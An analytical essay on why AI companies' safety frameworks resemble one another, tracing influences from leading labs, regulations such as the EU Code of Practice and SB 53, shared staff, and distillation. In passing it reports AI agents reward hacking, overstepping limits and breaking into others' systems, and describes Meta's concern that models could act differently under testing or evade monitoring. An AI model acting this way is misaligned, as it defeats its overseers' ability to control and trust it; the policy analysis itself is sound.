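If the risks themselves produce the agreement, developers with more capable models should agree more. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* provides a rough check by citing Concordia's website, which plots capability against safety for 47 models. OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both, and without them most of the difference between American and Chinese developers disappears. This fits the prediction, but the two labs also share a history and have more money than most to spend on both capability and safety. Changes over time within a single company would be a better test. For instance, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which would support the view if Zhipu did so because of its own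 test results.

If this view is right, developers should also arrive at the same concerns without contact with one another. Every developer can read what the others publish, so the realistic test is whether a company recorded an unexpected failure before it could have read about a similar one elsewhere. Alibaba's ROME case comes close to meeting this test, but reward hacking and agents that overstep their limits were familiar ideas by 2025, so the researchers may have recognised the behaviour because they had read about it.

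Finally, this view predicts that the labs will agree most where harm is easiest to measure, because test results can settle arguments there. In a cyber test, for example, the model either breaks in or does not. The three labs' frameworks do not follow this pattern. They are most alike on the automation of AI research, which is hard to measure, while Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks even though its models have carried some out. The inheritance view explains this better. The labs' testing fits the prediction more closely, because all three run cyber evaluations, Anthropic since February 2025.

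## The view that law and published templates produce the agreement

Companies can also write similar documents when they share neither staff nor dangers. Most publicly traded American companies describe their main risks in a section of the annual report headed "Risk Factors", because the securities regulator requires it. Safety frameworks could be alike for the same reason. If a law or pledge specifies what developers must cover, their documents will match even if their staff hold different beliefs and their models have different capabilities.

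The timing of the policies supports this view. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. METR noted that August that only three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already released detailed policies. In March 2025, a month after the French summit, METR's comparison covered twelve policies, and its December edition still covered twelve. Nine other companies are unlikely to have discovered the same dangers, or hired the same sort of people, in the months before a single deadline.

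### How organisations come to resemble one another

In a 1983 article, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They called the process "institutional isomorphism" and argued that it can continue even when it makes them no better at their work. They described three ways this happens, and AI companies provide an example of each.

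- Compulsion: an organisation changes because a government, or another organisation it depends on, puts pressure on it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) extends the company's first round of tests to any model that falls under the EU's AI Act or the new California and New York laws.
- Imitation under uncertainty: when nobody is sure what works, an organisation copies one that seems to be doing well. No one has established how much help with a weapon is too much, so a newcomer has good reason to look at what others wrote. Amazon's framework has "Critical Capability Thresholds", a term one word away from Google DeepMind's earlier "Critical Capability Levels".
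- Shared professional norms: people in an occupation learn what good practice is from the same courses, advisers and conferences. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a ready-made policy with placeholders, free for any developer to adapt. SaferAI, a French non-profit, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

It is hard to tell whether the agreement comes from professional norms or from inheritance, because METR also gave the three labs the idea of capability thresholds. Compulsion is easier to recognise because laws and pledges have dates and lists of the companies they apply to.

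### The pledges and laws in order

The Seoul commitments have no legal force. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu among the original signatories, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Four more companies joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, though Chinese developers have their own pledges and standards.

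Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough. But the commitments do not specify which severe risks they cover. They can explain why a company wrote a framework in early 2025, but not why it chose to write about bioweapons.

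The EU's Code of Practice does name the risks, and it has more force because it explains how to comply with a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but gives little detail on how. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to supply that detail. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary but brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code also complies with the Act. The safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4 and above.

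Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation (distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale). They set measurable levels of danger for each, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

The EU AI Act's duties underlying the Code of Practice have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed the Code, and xAI has since used some of its wording in its own framework. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act.

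California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Under the Code, a company instead sends its framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only in limited circumstances.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's 2023 framework put the damage threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses the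 same two figures as SB 53, which suggests that OpenAI took them from the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. In February 2026, Microsoft was already citing the act as a reason for changes to its framework, so a law can alter companies' documents well before it takes effect.

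The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest template and the shortest, at one page. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not break into other systems unintentionally.
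- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of it.

Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common auditor or testing method. In December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

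### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR's December 2025 edition, the latest, checks the twelve policies for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for models in use, accountability arrangements and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and nine specify when or how often the company runs evaluations. Eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

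The Seoul commitments mention nearly everything on METR's list, so a company that worked through the text clause by clause would produce a policy with most of the same elements. But some policies left out central parts of what the companies promised. Three of the twelve had no thresholds, and four gave no conditions for halting development. These gaps show the limits of a pledge, because the missing parts are also the ones most likely to prevent a release.

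A further six of the original sixteen signatories had no policy on METR's list at all: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. (The Future of Life Institute does count Zhipu's framework as published.)

The companies agreed more closely on which risks to cover than the Seoul pledge required. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons and at least ten cover cyberattacks. The companies could have taken these risks from the three labs' published policies, from governments, or from tests of their own models, but not from the pledge.

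Six policies cover AI that does AI research. Three belong to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the others to Microsoft, a long-standing investor in OpenAI, Amazon, a long-standing investor in Anthropic, and Magic, a start-up that borrowed METR's term for autonomous replication. This pattern seems to reflect personal and business ties more than a template. The three labs' frameworks are most alike on automated AI research, yet the Code does not list it among its four risks. The Code mentions it only as a possible source of loss of control and as one of many model capabilities that developers should consider when they look for risks.

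METR also notes two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks emphasise the risks of particular uses, not only catastrophes. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips and also releases models, lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. Its customers are far more likely to face a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool than a bioweapons attack. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments, so companies can follow the same pledge and still disagree about which risks to prioritise. METR (2025) noted both exceptions in March, before the Code was final, so they are not evidence that companies resist a template that does name the risks.

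Microsoft's framework is better evidence of the effect such a template can have, because the company recorded why it made its changes. Microsoft traces the framework to the Seoul commitments. The first version, published in February 2025, covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. A year later Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two risks on the Code's list that it had left out. Its change log describes this as an update "following finalization" of the Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53.

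The wording also suggests that the Code is a shared source. Microsoft describes harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the Code, uses the phrase "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose such similar wording.

For the three original risks, Microsoft's framework defines four levels of capability, from low to critical, and the requirements for each. For the two new risks, Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models and what risk to accept. If Microsoft had added these risks because it found them in its own models, it would probably have had some test results first. Microsoft is not purely a case of legal influence, though. OpenAI's first framework also graded risks from low to critical,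 so the form of Microsoft's thresholds may have come from a lab.

### Where the templates came from

The three labs had frameworks before any of these pledges and laws existed, which is the main difficulty for this view. The templates cannot have produced those first frameworks and may have done little more than pass them on. If so, law would be one of the ways the labs' ideas reached other companies.

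METR's role supports this suspicion. It proposed capability thresholds to the labs in 2023. After Seoul, it described the common elements of the three labs' policies as a more detailed account of the commitments made there. It then contributed to the Code and, once the Code was final, turned it into an example framework for other developers. SB 53 also gives some legal weight to whatever the leading companies already agree on, because it requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

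*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the Code came about. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and is enthusiastic about the Code, so he may overrate how much it changes. Nine experts led the drafting, which took ten months and four drafts. They included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. METR and RAND took part, and developers attended more than ten workshops. The table mostly follows Campos in separating existing company practice from what the drafters added.

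| Part of the Code | What companies already did | What the drafters added |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of risks | Each company picked its own | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a search for others |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds in most frameworks | Measurable levels, with a forecast of when models will pass the highest one reached so far |
| Scenarios | Only Meta described its scenarios publicly | Scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm |
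| Size of the risk | Some labs probably made private estimates | An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Model reports | "System cards", sometimes published after the model's release | A report to the AI Office by the time of release, with room for outside evaluators' findings |
| Responsibility | Bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | A named executive for each risk, an oversight committee and internal audit |
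| Incidents | Little reporting | Fixed deadlines, as short as two days when an incident disrupts critical infrastructure |

The companies therefore supplied the basic design, a framework with thresholds, tests, safeguards and a report on each model. Campos thinks the section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable changes little. Much of the rest came from older industries. Campos points out that chemical plants, airlines and nuclear operators manage risk through similar steps, and that banks have long separated the people who take a risk from those who monitor it and those who audit the monitoring. None of this depended on the AI safety community. CSET also judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices".

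The companies that had to follow the template also helped write it, and they could weaken parts they did not like. According to Campos, three of the four drafts contained whistleblower protection but the last did not, probably because one of the largest companies objected. CSET found that, under the final text, companies should still inform staff of their whistleblower policy and commit not to retaliate, so a softer version seems to have survived.

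The White House accord originated instead at Meta, whose chief executive did not come from the three labs. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported, citing an unnamed source, that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He then discussed a set of principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). The accord names cyber, biological and chemical dangers, the same ones that Meta's own framework covers.

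The accord's clause on unintended hacking is harder to trace to any earlier framework. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into other companies' systems the summer before, and those incidents probably influenced the clause more than earlier frameworks did. But these four companies had published their own frameworks long before they signed the accord, so it cannot explain why those frameworks are alike.

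The Code's treatment of manipulation is the best evidence that it did more than repeat the labs' views. When the Code came out in July 2025, Anthropic had no threshold for manipulation and OpenAI had recently dropped it as a critical risk. Both signed the Code and so had to assess manipulation, and OpenAI brought it back only in the document it wrote for regulators. Microsoft also added manipulation, but this is weaker evidence because Google DeepMind had added a critical level for it five months before Microsoft did, so Microsoft may have been following a lab as well as the Code.

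Loss of control is a less clear case. The three labs had worried about it for years, and so had Bengio, one of the Code's chairs. Microsoft adopted this concern after the Code, probably taking it from the community through a regulator.

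## Whether the other developers are independent cases

If Microsoft took its concern about loss of control from the AI safety community through a regulator, its framework adds little to the evidence that the danger is real. The same doubt applies to Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers. Eight companies' agreement with the three labs counts as eight confirmations only if each company reached its view separately.

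Anthropologists met this difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in 350 societies. He had found that certain customs were more common in complex societies, and concluded that societies develop through the same stages. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. Unless Tylor could rule that out, he did not know how many independent cases he had. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

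AI developers can inherit ideas through their founders and staff, and borrow them from published frameworks and tests. They can also get ideas from a law or pledge that sets out what many companies should write, a source Galton did not mention.

One way to limit the problem of cases influencing each other is to compare cases that are far apart. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White published a sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, drawn from about 200 groups of closely related cultures. Nobody can do the same with eight companies that all read the same research, so the remaining option is to look for signs of borrowing in each case.

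### Signs of borrowing

Timing is the most useful sign of independence when the dates are reliable. A developer that worked on a danger before it had any contact with the three labs, their former staff or their documents did not get the idea from them. But contact with a public document can begin on the day it appears. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started that year, so they had at most a few months to form their priorities before it appeared. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* dates Zhipu to 2019 and its first GLM model to March 2021, so Zhipu had two and a half years after that model to show its own concern about a danger before the framework came out. Even then, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had been public since 2016.

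A shared detail is evidence of borrowing when nothing about the subject requires it. Magic's policy, for example, uses METR's term for autonomous replication. Round numbers are weaker evidence. xAI's framework of August 2025 focuses on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (xAI, 2025). California's SB 53, which took effect four months later, uses the same dollar figure but sets the casualty figure at 50 deaths or serious injuries. xAI may have been following a draft law, or it may have picked a round number.

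When a developer explicitly cites another's work, it did not arrive at the cited item independently. xAI credits Anthropic with the test it uses for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, and cites OpenAI's account of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of questions that the Shanghai AI Laboratory also used. To decide which steps towards a biological weapon its models must not help with, xAI worked with RAND, SecureBio (a biosecurity group), NIST (the American standards agency) and EBRC (a consortium of engineering biologists).

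A company that uses someone else's test may still have decided independently that it needed one. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, because nobody expects a company to list everything its staff have read.

The three explanations predict different patterns of these signs:

| | Inherited agreement | The risks themselves | Law and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should agree most | Developers with staff or advisers from the three labs or their community | Developers with the most capable models | Developers under the same law or pledge |
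| When a concern should appear | After such people arrive | When a developer's own models show the ability or fault | Around a deadline, or soon after the text comes out |
| Which details should match | The labs' terms, methods and cut-offs | Test results and accidents, described in each developer's own words | Lists and phrases from the law or pledge |
| Where agreement should be strongest | Loss of control and automated AI research | Dangers that tests measure well, such as cyberattacks | Whatever the text names |
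| What would count against it | A developer that acts on a concern without such contact | Equally capable developers that test their models and reach different priorities | Action before any rule, or different priorities under the same rule |

### Founders, advisers and testers

Of the outside developers, xAI began with the closest ties to the three labs. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, and Igor Babuschkin, who helped him start xAI, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised the company from the beginning. xAI's framework cites three works he co-wrote: WMDP, the honesty test MASK, and a paper on the values of AI systems, which it cites when discussing loss of control. xAI's interest in loss of control can therefore be explained without pointing to any law.

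Of Mistral's three founders, Arthur Mensch had been a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had been at Meta, which has since hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three founders had worked on building models rather than on safety. A former employer is only a possible influence on a developer's safety priorities, because a researcher can spend years at a lab without taking much interest in its safety work.

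Zhipu and Moonshot have few known ties to the three labs but close ties to each other. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua University. Egypt Independent reports that he taught Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, and in 2014 recommended him for a scholarship, calling Yang his most talented student in recent years. Yang's two co-founders were his schoolmates at Tsinghua, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Moonshot AI*. If Zhipu and Moonshot agree about a risk, their founders may have learned about it at the same university.

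Yang also has an American background. He finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 (Fortune, 2026) and, according to the blog entropytown (2025), a weak source, worked at Google Brain and Meta AI. Amodei and Olah were at Google Brain when they wrote *Concrete Problems*, but Yang was not a co-author.

Tsinghua is also where much of China's contact with foreign AI safety work takes place. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association's listed address and telephone number are at the university. The paper traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. According to the paper, the subject gained standing in 2023, after prominent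 Chinese figures attended the British government's summit at Bletchley Park and signed a statement on extinction risk from Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety. The Center thus helped spread concern about AI safety in China as well as at xAI.

The other Chinese developers are harder to classify. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, had run its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. His career is weak evidence about the careers of the researchers he hired. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead research on its Seed models. Alibaba's founders started an online marketplace in 1999, so their backgrounds are no guide to those of its AI staff.

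Outside testers and suppliers can connect companies that share no staff. Irregular, for example, ran cyber tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta. Interconnects reports that American data companies have begun selling Chinese developers reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way to score them), though the size of this trade is uncertain. If the scoring has a loophole, every model trained on those tasks can learn to exploit it, so an American and a Chinese developer might report the same fault because they bought the same product. Philanthropic funders and industry forums may also connect developers.

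### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, and it can happen between two companies whose staff have never met. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, sometimes including the written reasoning. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading ones forbid others to distil them.

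In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities that American labs had developed (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models, and that accounts linked to them had disguised their access through third parties.

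Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Among other things, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

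DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the memo. It had still not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims when *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported Anthropic's claims. CNN had asked all three accused companies for comment.

Moonshot did deny similar accusations that followed the July release of its Kimi K3 model, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN article. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, had by then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. China's commerce ministry answered that the Americans had no actual evidence and were applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.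 In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

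Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' own records. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The accusers are also not fully independent of each other. Anthropic says that in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and helped confirm who was responsible.

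The claim about Fable is weaker than those from February. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence for it. In Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian article that draws on TechCrunch, researcher Braden Hancock points out that Fable had been public only since 1 July. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, which he thinks left too little time to generate the data and train on it. According to Interconnects, distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

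The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which a notable share of Kimi K3's answers identified the model as Claude. This is hard to explain without some borrowing, because no feature of the technology would lead a Chinese model to call itself Claude. Kimi K3 might have learned to do so from distillation, or from ordinary web pages that contain Claude's answers.

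Western companies have also built on other developers' models. Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, according to Dir.bg. Fortune reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5.

Distillation mainly weakens evidence about the models. A model trained on Claude's outputs may reproduce some of Claude's abilities and faults, so finding the same danger in both would not count as two independent findings. Distillation is much less likely to pass on a company's reasons for worrying about that danger. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. DeepSeek may also have used Claude to serve a Chinese priority. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably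 to train its own models to avoid such topics.

### How many separate cases remain

An invented example shows how much these connections matter. Suppose that Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about a risk, and that each is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example with the three labs. If *k* of the judgements are independent, the chance that the shared answer is right is 0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ).

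| Illustrative grouping | Separate cases | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer judges alone | 8 | 99.9% |
| Meta, xAI and Mistral share one judgement; Zhipu and Moonshot share another | 5 | 98.6% |
| The three Western developers share one judgement; the five Chinese ones share another | 2 | 84.5% |
| All eight take their answer from one source | 1 | 70% |

Companies seldom copy one another completely. Statisticians allow for this with a number *d*, which runs from 0 when the members of a group answer independently to 1 when they always answer alike. A group of *m* developers then counts as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*d*) separate cases. If *d* is 0.5, the three Western developers count as 1.5 cases and the five Chinese ones as about 1.7, so the eight together count as little more than three. The value of *d* is unknown and probably differs by risk.

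Connections between developers matter less when the developers disagree. If two companies whose founders have similar backgrounds set different priorities, those backgrounds cannot have been enough to determine the priorities.

DeepSeek is the closest to an independent case. Its founder came from finance, the company did not sign the Seoul commitments, and it has no adviser like Hendrycks to connect it with the safety community. Alibaba is the other candidate. It did not sign the commitments either, and it recorded the ROME incident before the American companies disclosed theirs, but a company of its size has many more ways to pick up ideas from outside.

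DeepSeek is far from completely separate from the three labs. Its researchers can read everything those labs publish, and some may have worked or studied abroad. Anthropic attributes only about 1% of the exchanges it counted to DeepSeek, but if that accusation and OpenAI's are true, a fault that DeepSeek's models share with Claude or GPT may have been copied from them. If DeepSeek decided to test for a severe risk, or to delay a release because of one, that would still be better evidence of independent convergence than the same decision at xAI.

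## Whether Meta's priorities changed with its staff

Meta replaced its AI leadership between its first and second safety frameworks, so its stated priorities can be compared before and after the change. The same comparison is not possible for DeepSeek or xAI. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, did not treat loss of control as a risk. That summer, Meta set up a new AI division and staffed it largely with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its second framework, from April 2026, added loss of control as a risk.

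The inheritance view predicts this order of events, but any of several other events in the same fourteen months could also have led Meta to change the framework. The EU published its Code of Practice, California passed SB 53, and Meta built a much more capable model and stopped publishing the weights of its best one.

### The framework of February 2025

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented the company's first framework as fulfilling its Seoul commitment, and also argued for open-source AI. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called the framework "a refreshing concession" that some models might be too dangerous to release, but also found "concerning omissions and ambiguities" in it.

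The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta (2025) called its method "outcomes-led". It chose the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, described "threat scenarios" that could lead to each one, and tested for the abilities a model would need in each scenario. For example, one outcome was widespread economic damage from fraud. In the scenario for it, a model ran whole scams by itself, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money, so Meta would test for long-range planning and the use of online tools. Meta argued for this method on the grounds that models' abilities change quickly, while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same.

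A risk had to meet four criteria to be included:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a path to the outcome and simulate part of it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can already cause it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Meta then sorted models into three levels. It would release a "moderate" model. A "high" model gave significant help towards a threat scenario, and Meta would keep it within a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. If safeguards could not prevent this, Meta would stop development.

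Two provisions weakened the promise to stop. Before stopping work on a model rated critical, Meta would look for other obstacles between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, after which the model's rating could drop to high. The word "uniquely" also made the critical rating hard to reach, since a model could fall short merely because a rival's model offered the same help.

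Meta did mention two of the main concerns of the three labs in passing. It said that deception could make test results unreliable, and that automated AI research could increase a model's other abilities. Its staff therefore knew about both ideas before the summer of 2025, but did not treat either as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

### Who joined, and when

The staff changes began with Meta's AI leadership. On 12 June 2025 Alexandr Wang announced that he was leaving Scale AI, the data-labelling company he had co-founded, to work on "superintelligence efforts" at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's deal with Scale gave it 49% of the company and that Wang planned to bring some Scale employees with him. He became Meta's Chief AI Officer, and by the end of June Mark Zuckerberg had put the company's AI work under Wang in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

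In *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, Jackson (2025) counted eleven recruits besides Wang: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT at OpenAI, joined in June and became the division's chief scientist in late July, according to Fortune (2025).

Most of these people were known for building models. The most relevant recruit here is Summer Yue, who moved from Scale AI in July to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). IQ.wiki reports that she worked at Google Brain and DeepMind from 2018, and in 2023 joined Scale, where she founded a laboratory for testing models and trying to make them misbehave. Neither source is strong, but Meta's first safety report on its new models lists Yue as the contact, which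 supports their account of her role.

Yue and Wang both came from a company that tested other developers' models, and Yue also had a Google background. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known sceptic about loss of control, left the same year. All the hires with known start dates arrived about nine months or more before the second framework.

### The framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026, the day before the company launched Muse Spark, the new division's first model. The framework keeps the outcomes-led method, the four criteria and the three levels. Meta had developed this design before the newcomers arrived, and they would probably have replaced it if they had simply brought in another lab's framework.

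The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. If an attack succeeds one time in ten with existing tools and four times in ten with a new model, the model contributes substantially to the attack but does not uniquely enable it, because the attack could happen without it. The old framework would have rated this model high at most. The new one rates it high if the danger comes from deployment, and critical if the danger arises while Meta is still developing it. A model can also still be rated critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

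| | February 2025 | April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber; chemical and biological | Loss of control added; nuclear, radiological and physical autonomy under study | Broader |
| Standard for "critical" | Uniquely enables a scenario | Also met if continued development could substantially contribute to one | Easier to trigger |
| Action at "critical" | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Weaker |
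| Action at "high" | Do not release; reduce risk to moderate | Deploy with mitigations that reduce risk to moderate | Softer wording, similar condition |
| Access to a "high" model | Core research team only | "Heightened access controls" | Less specific |
| Baseline for "net new" | Existing tools | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Stricter |
| Main cyberattack scenario | Target with the best available security | Target with security typical of its kind | Easier to trigger |
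| Pass marks | None; Meta thought fixed numbers impossible | Example scores for several tests | More specific |
| Models covered | Those at or beyond the most advanced level | Those likely to surpass Meta's own in a covered risk, or trained with 10²⁶ operations | Broader |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | More specific |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each release, and a model spec | Broader |
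| Reports by employees | Not covered | A whistleblower protocol, still in development | New |

Meta's change log records the weaker action at the critical risk level. The new text allows development to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so on paper, Meta would still have to stop developing a model it could not make safe. But the default has changed from stopping to continuing under conditions, and the people developing the model judge whether Meta has met those conditions.

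The new baseline brings Meta closer to the three labs. Under the old wording, a danger stopped being "net new" once any earlier AI model could cause it. Meta now compares a model's dangers with those in a world without general-purpose AI, much as Google does with a world without generative AI.

### How Meta defines loss of control

For loss of control, unlike its other two domains, Meta examines whether its means of control could fail rather than listing the disasters that might follow, because it thinks many of them are unforeseeable. It concentrates on two means of control. One is evaluating a model before deployment, which could fail if AI development outran Meta's testing or if a model behaved differently in tests than in use. The other is monitoring a model in operation, which the model might disable or evade.

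Meta tests models in two stages. Simple tasks show whether a model has the minimum abilities involved, such as finishing software work that takes a professional two hours. A model that passes moves on to realistic tasks, including research typical of a senior engineer at Meta. Meta also watches for faster progress across the field. One sign would be models mastering at least two recent benchmarks in each of several subjects within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

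This combination of an engineer's work and the pace of progress resembles Anthropic's and Google's thresholds for automated AI research, although Meta places it under loss of control. Meta lists autonomous replication, the danger that METR's founders started from, only among the threats it is still studying, along with the gradual erosion of human oversight.

In 2025 Meta started from a specific disaster and reasoned back to the abilities behind it. It made an exception for loss of control, where it starts from the safeguards and assumes that catastrophe would "eventually materialize" if they failed. This suggests that Meta decided to include the risk before it had a way to fit it into its method. New staff or a new rule would explain that decision more easily than the method itself does.

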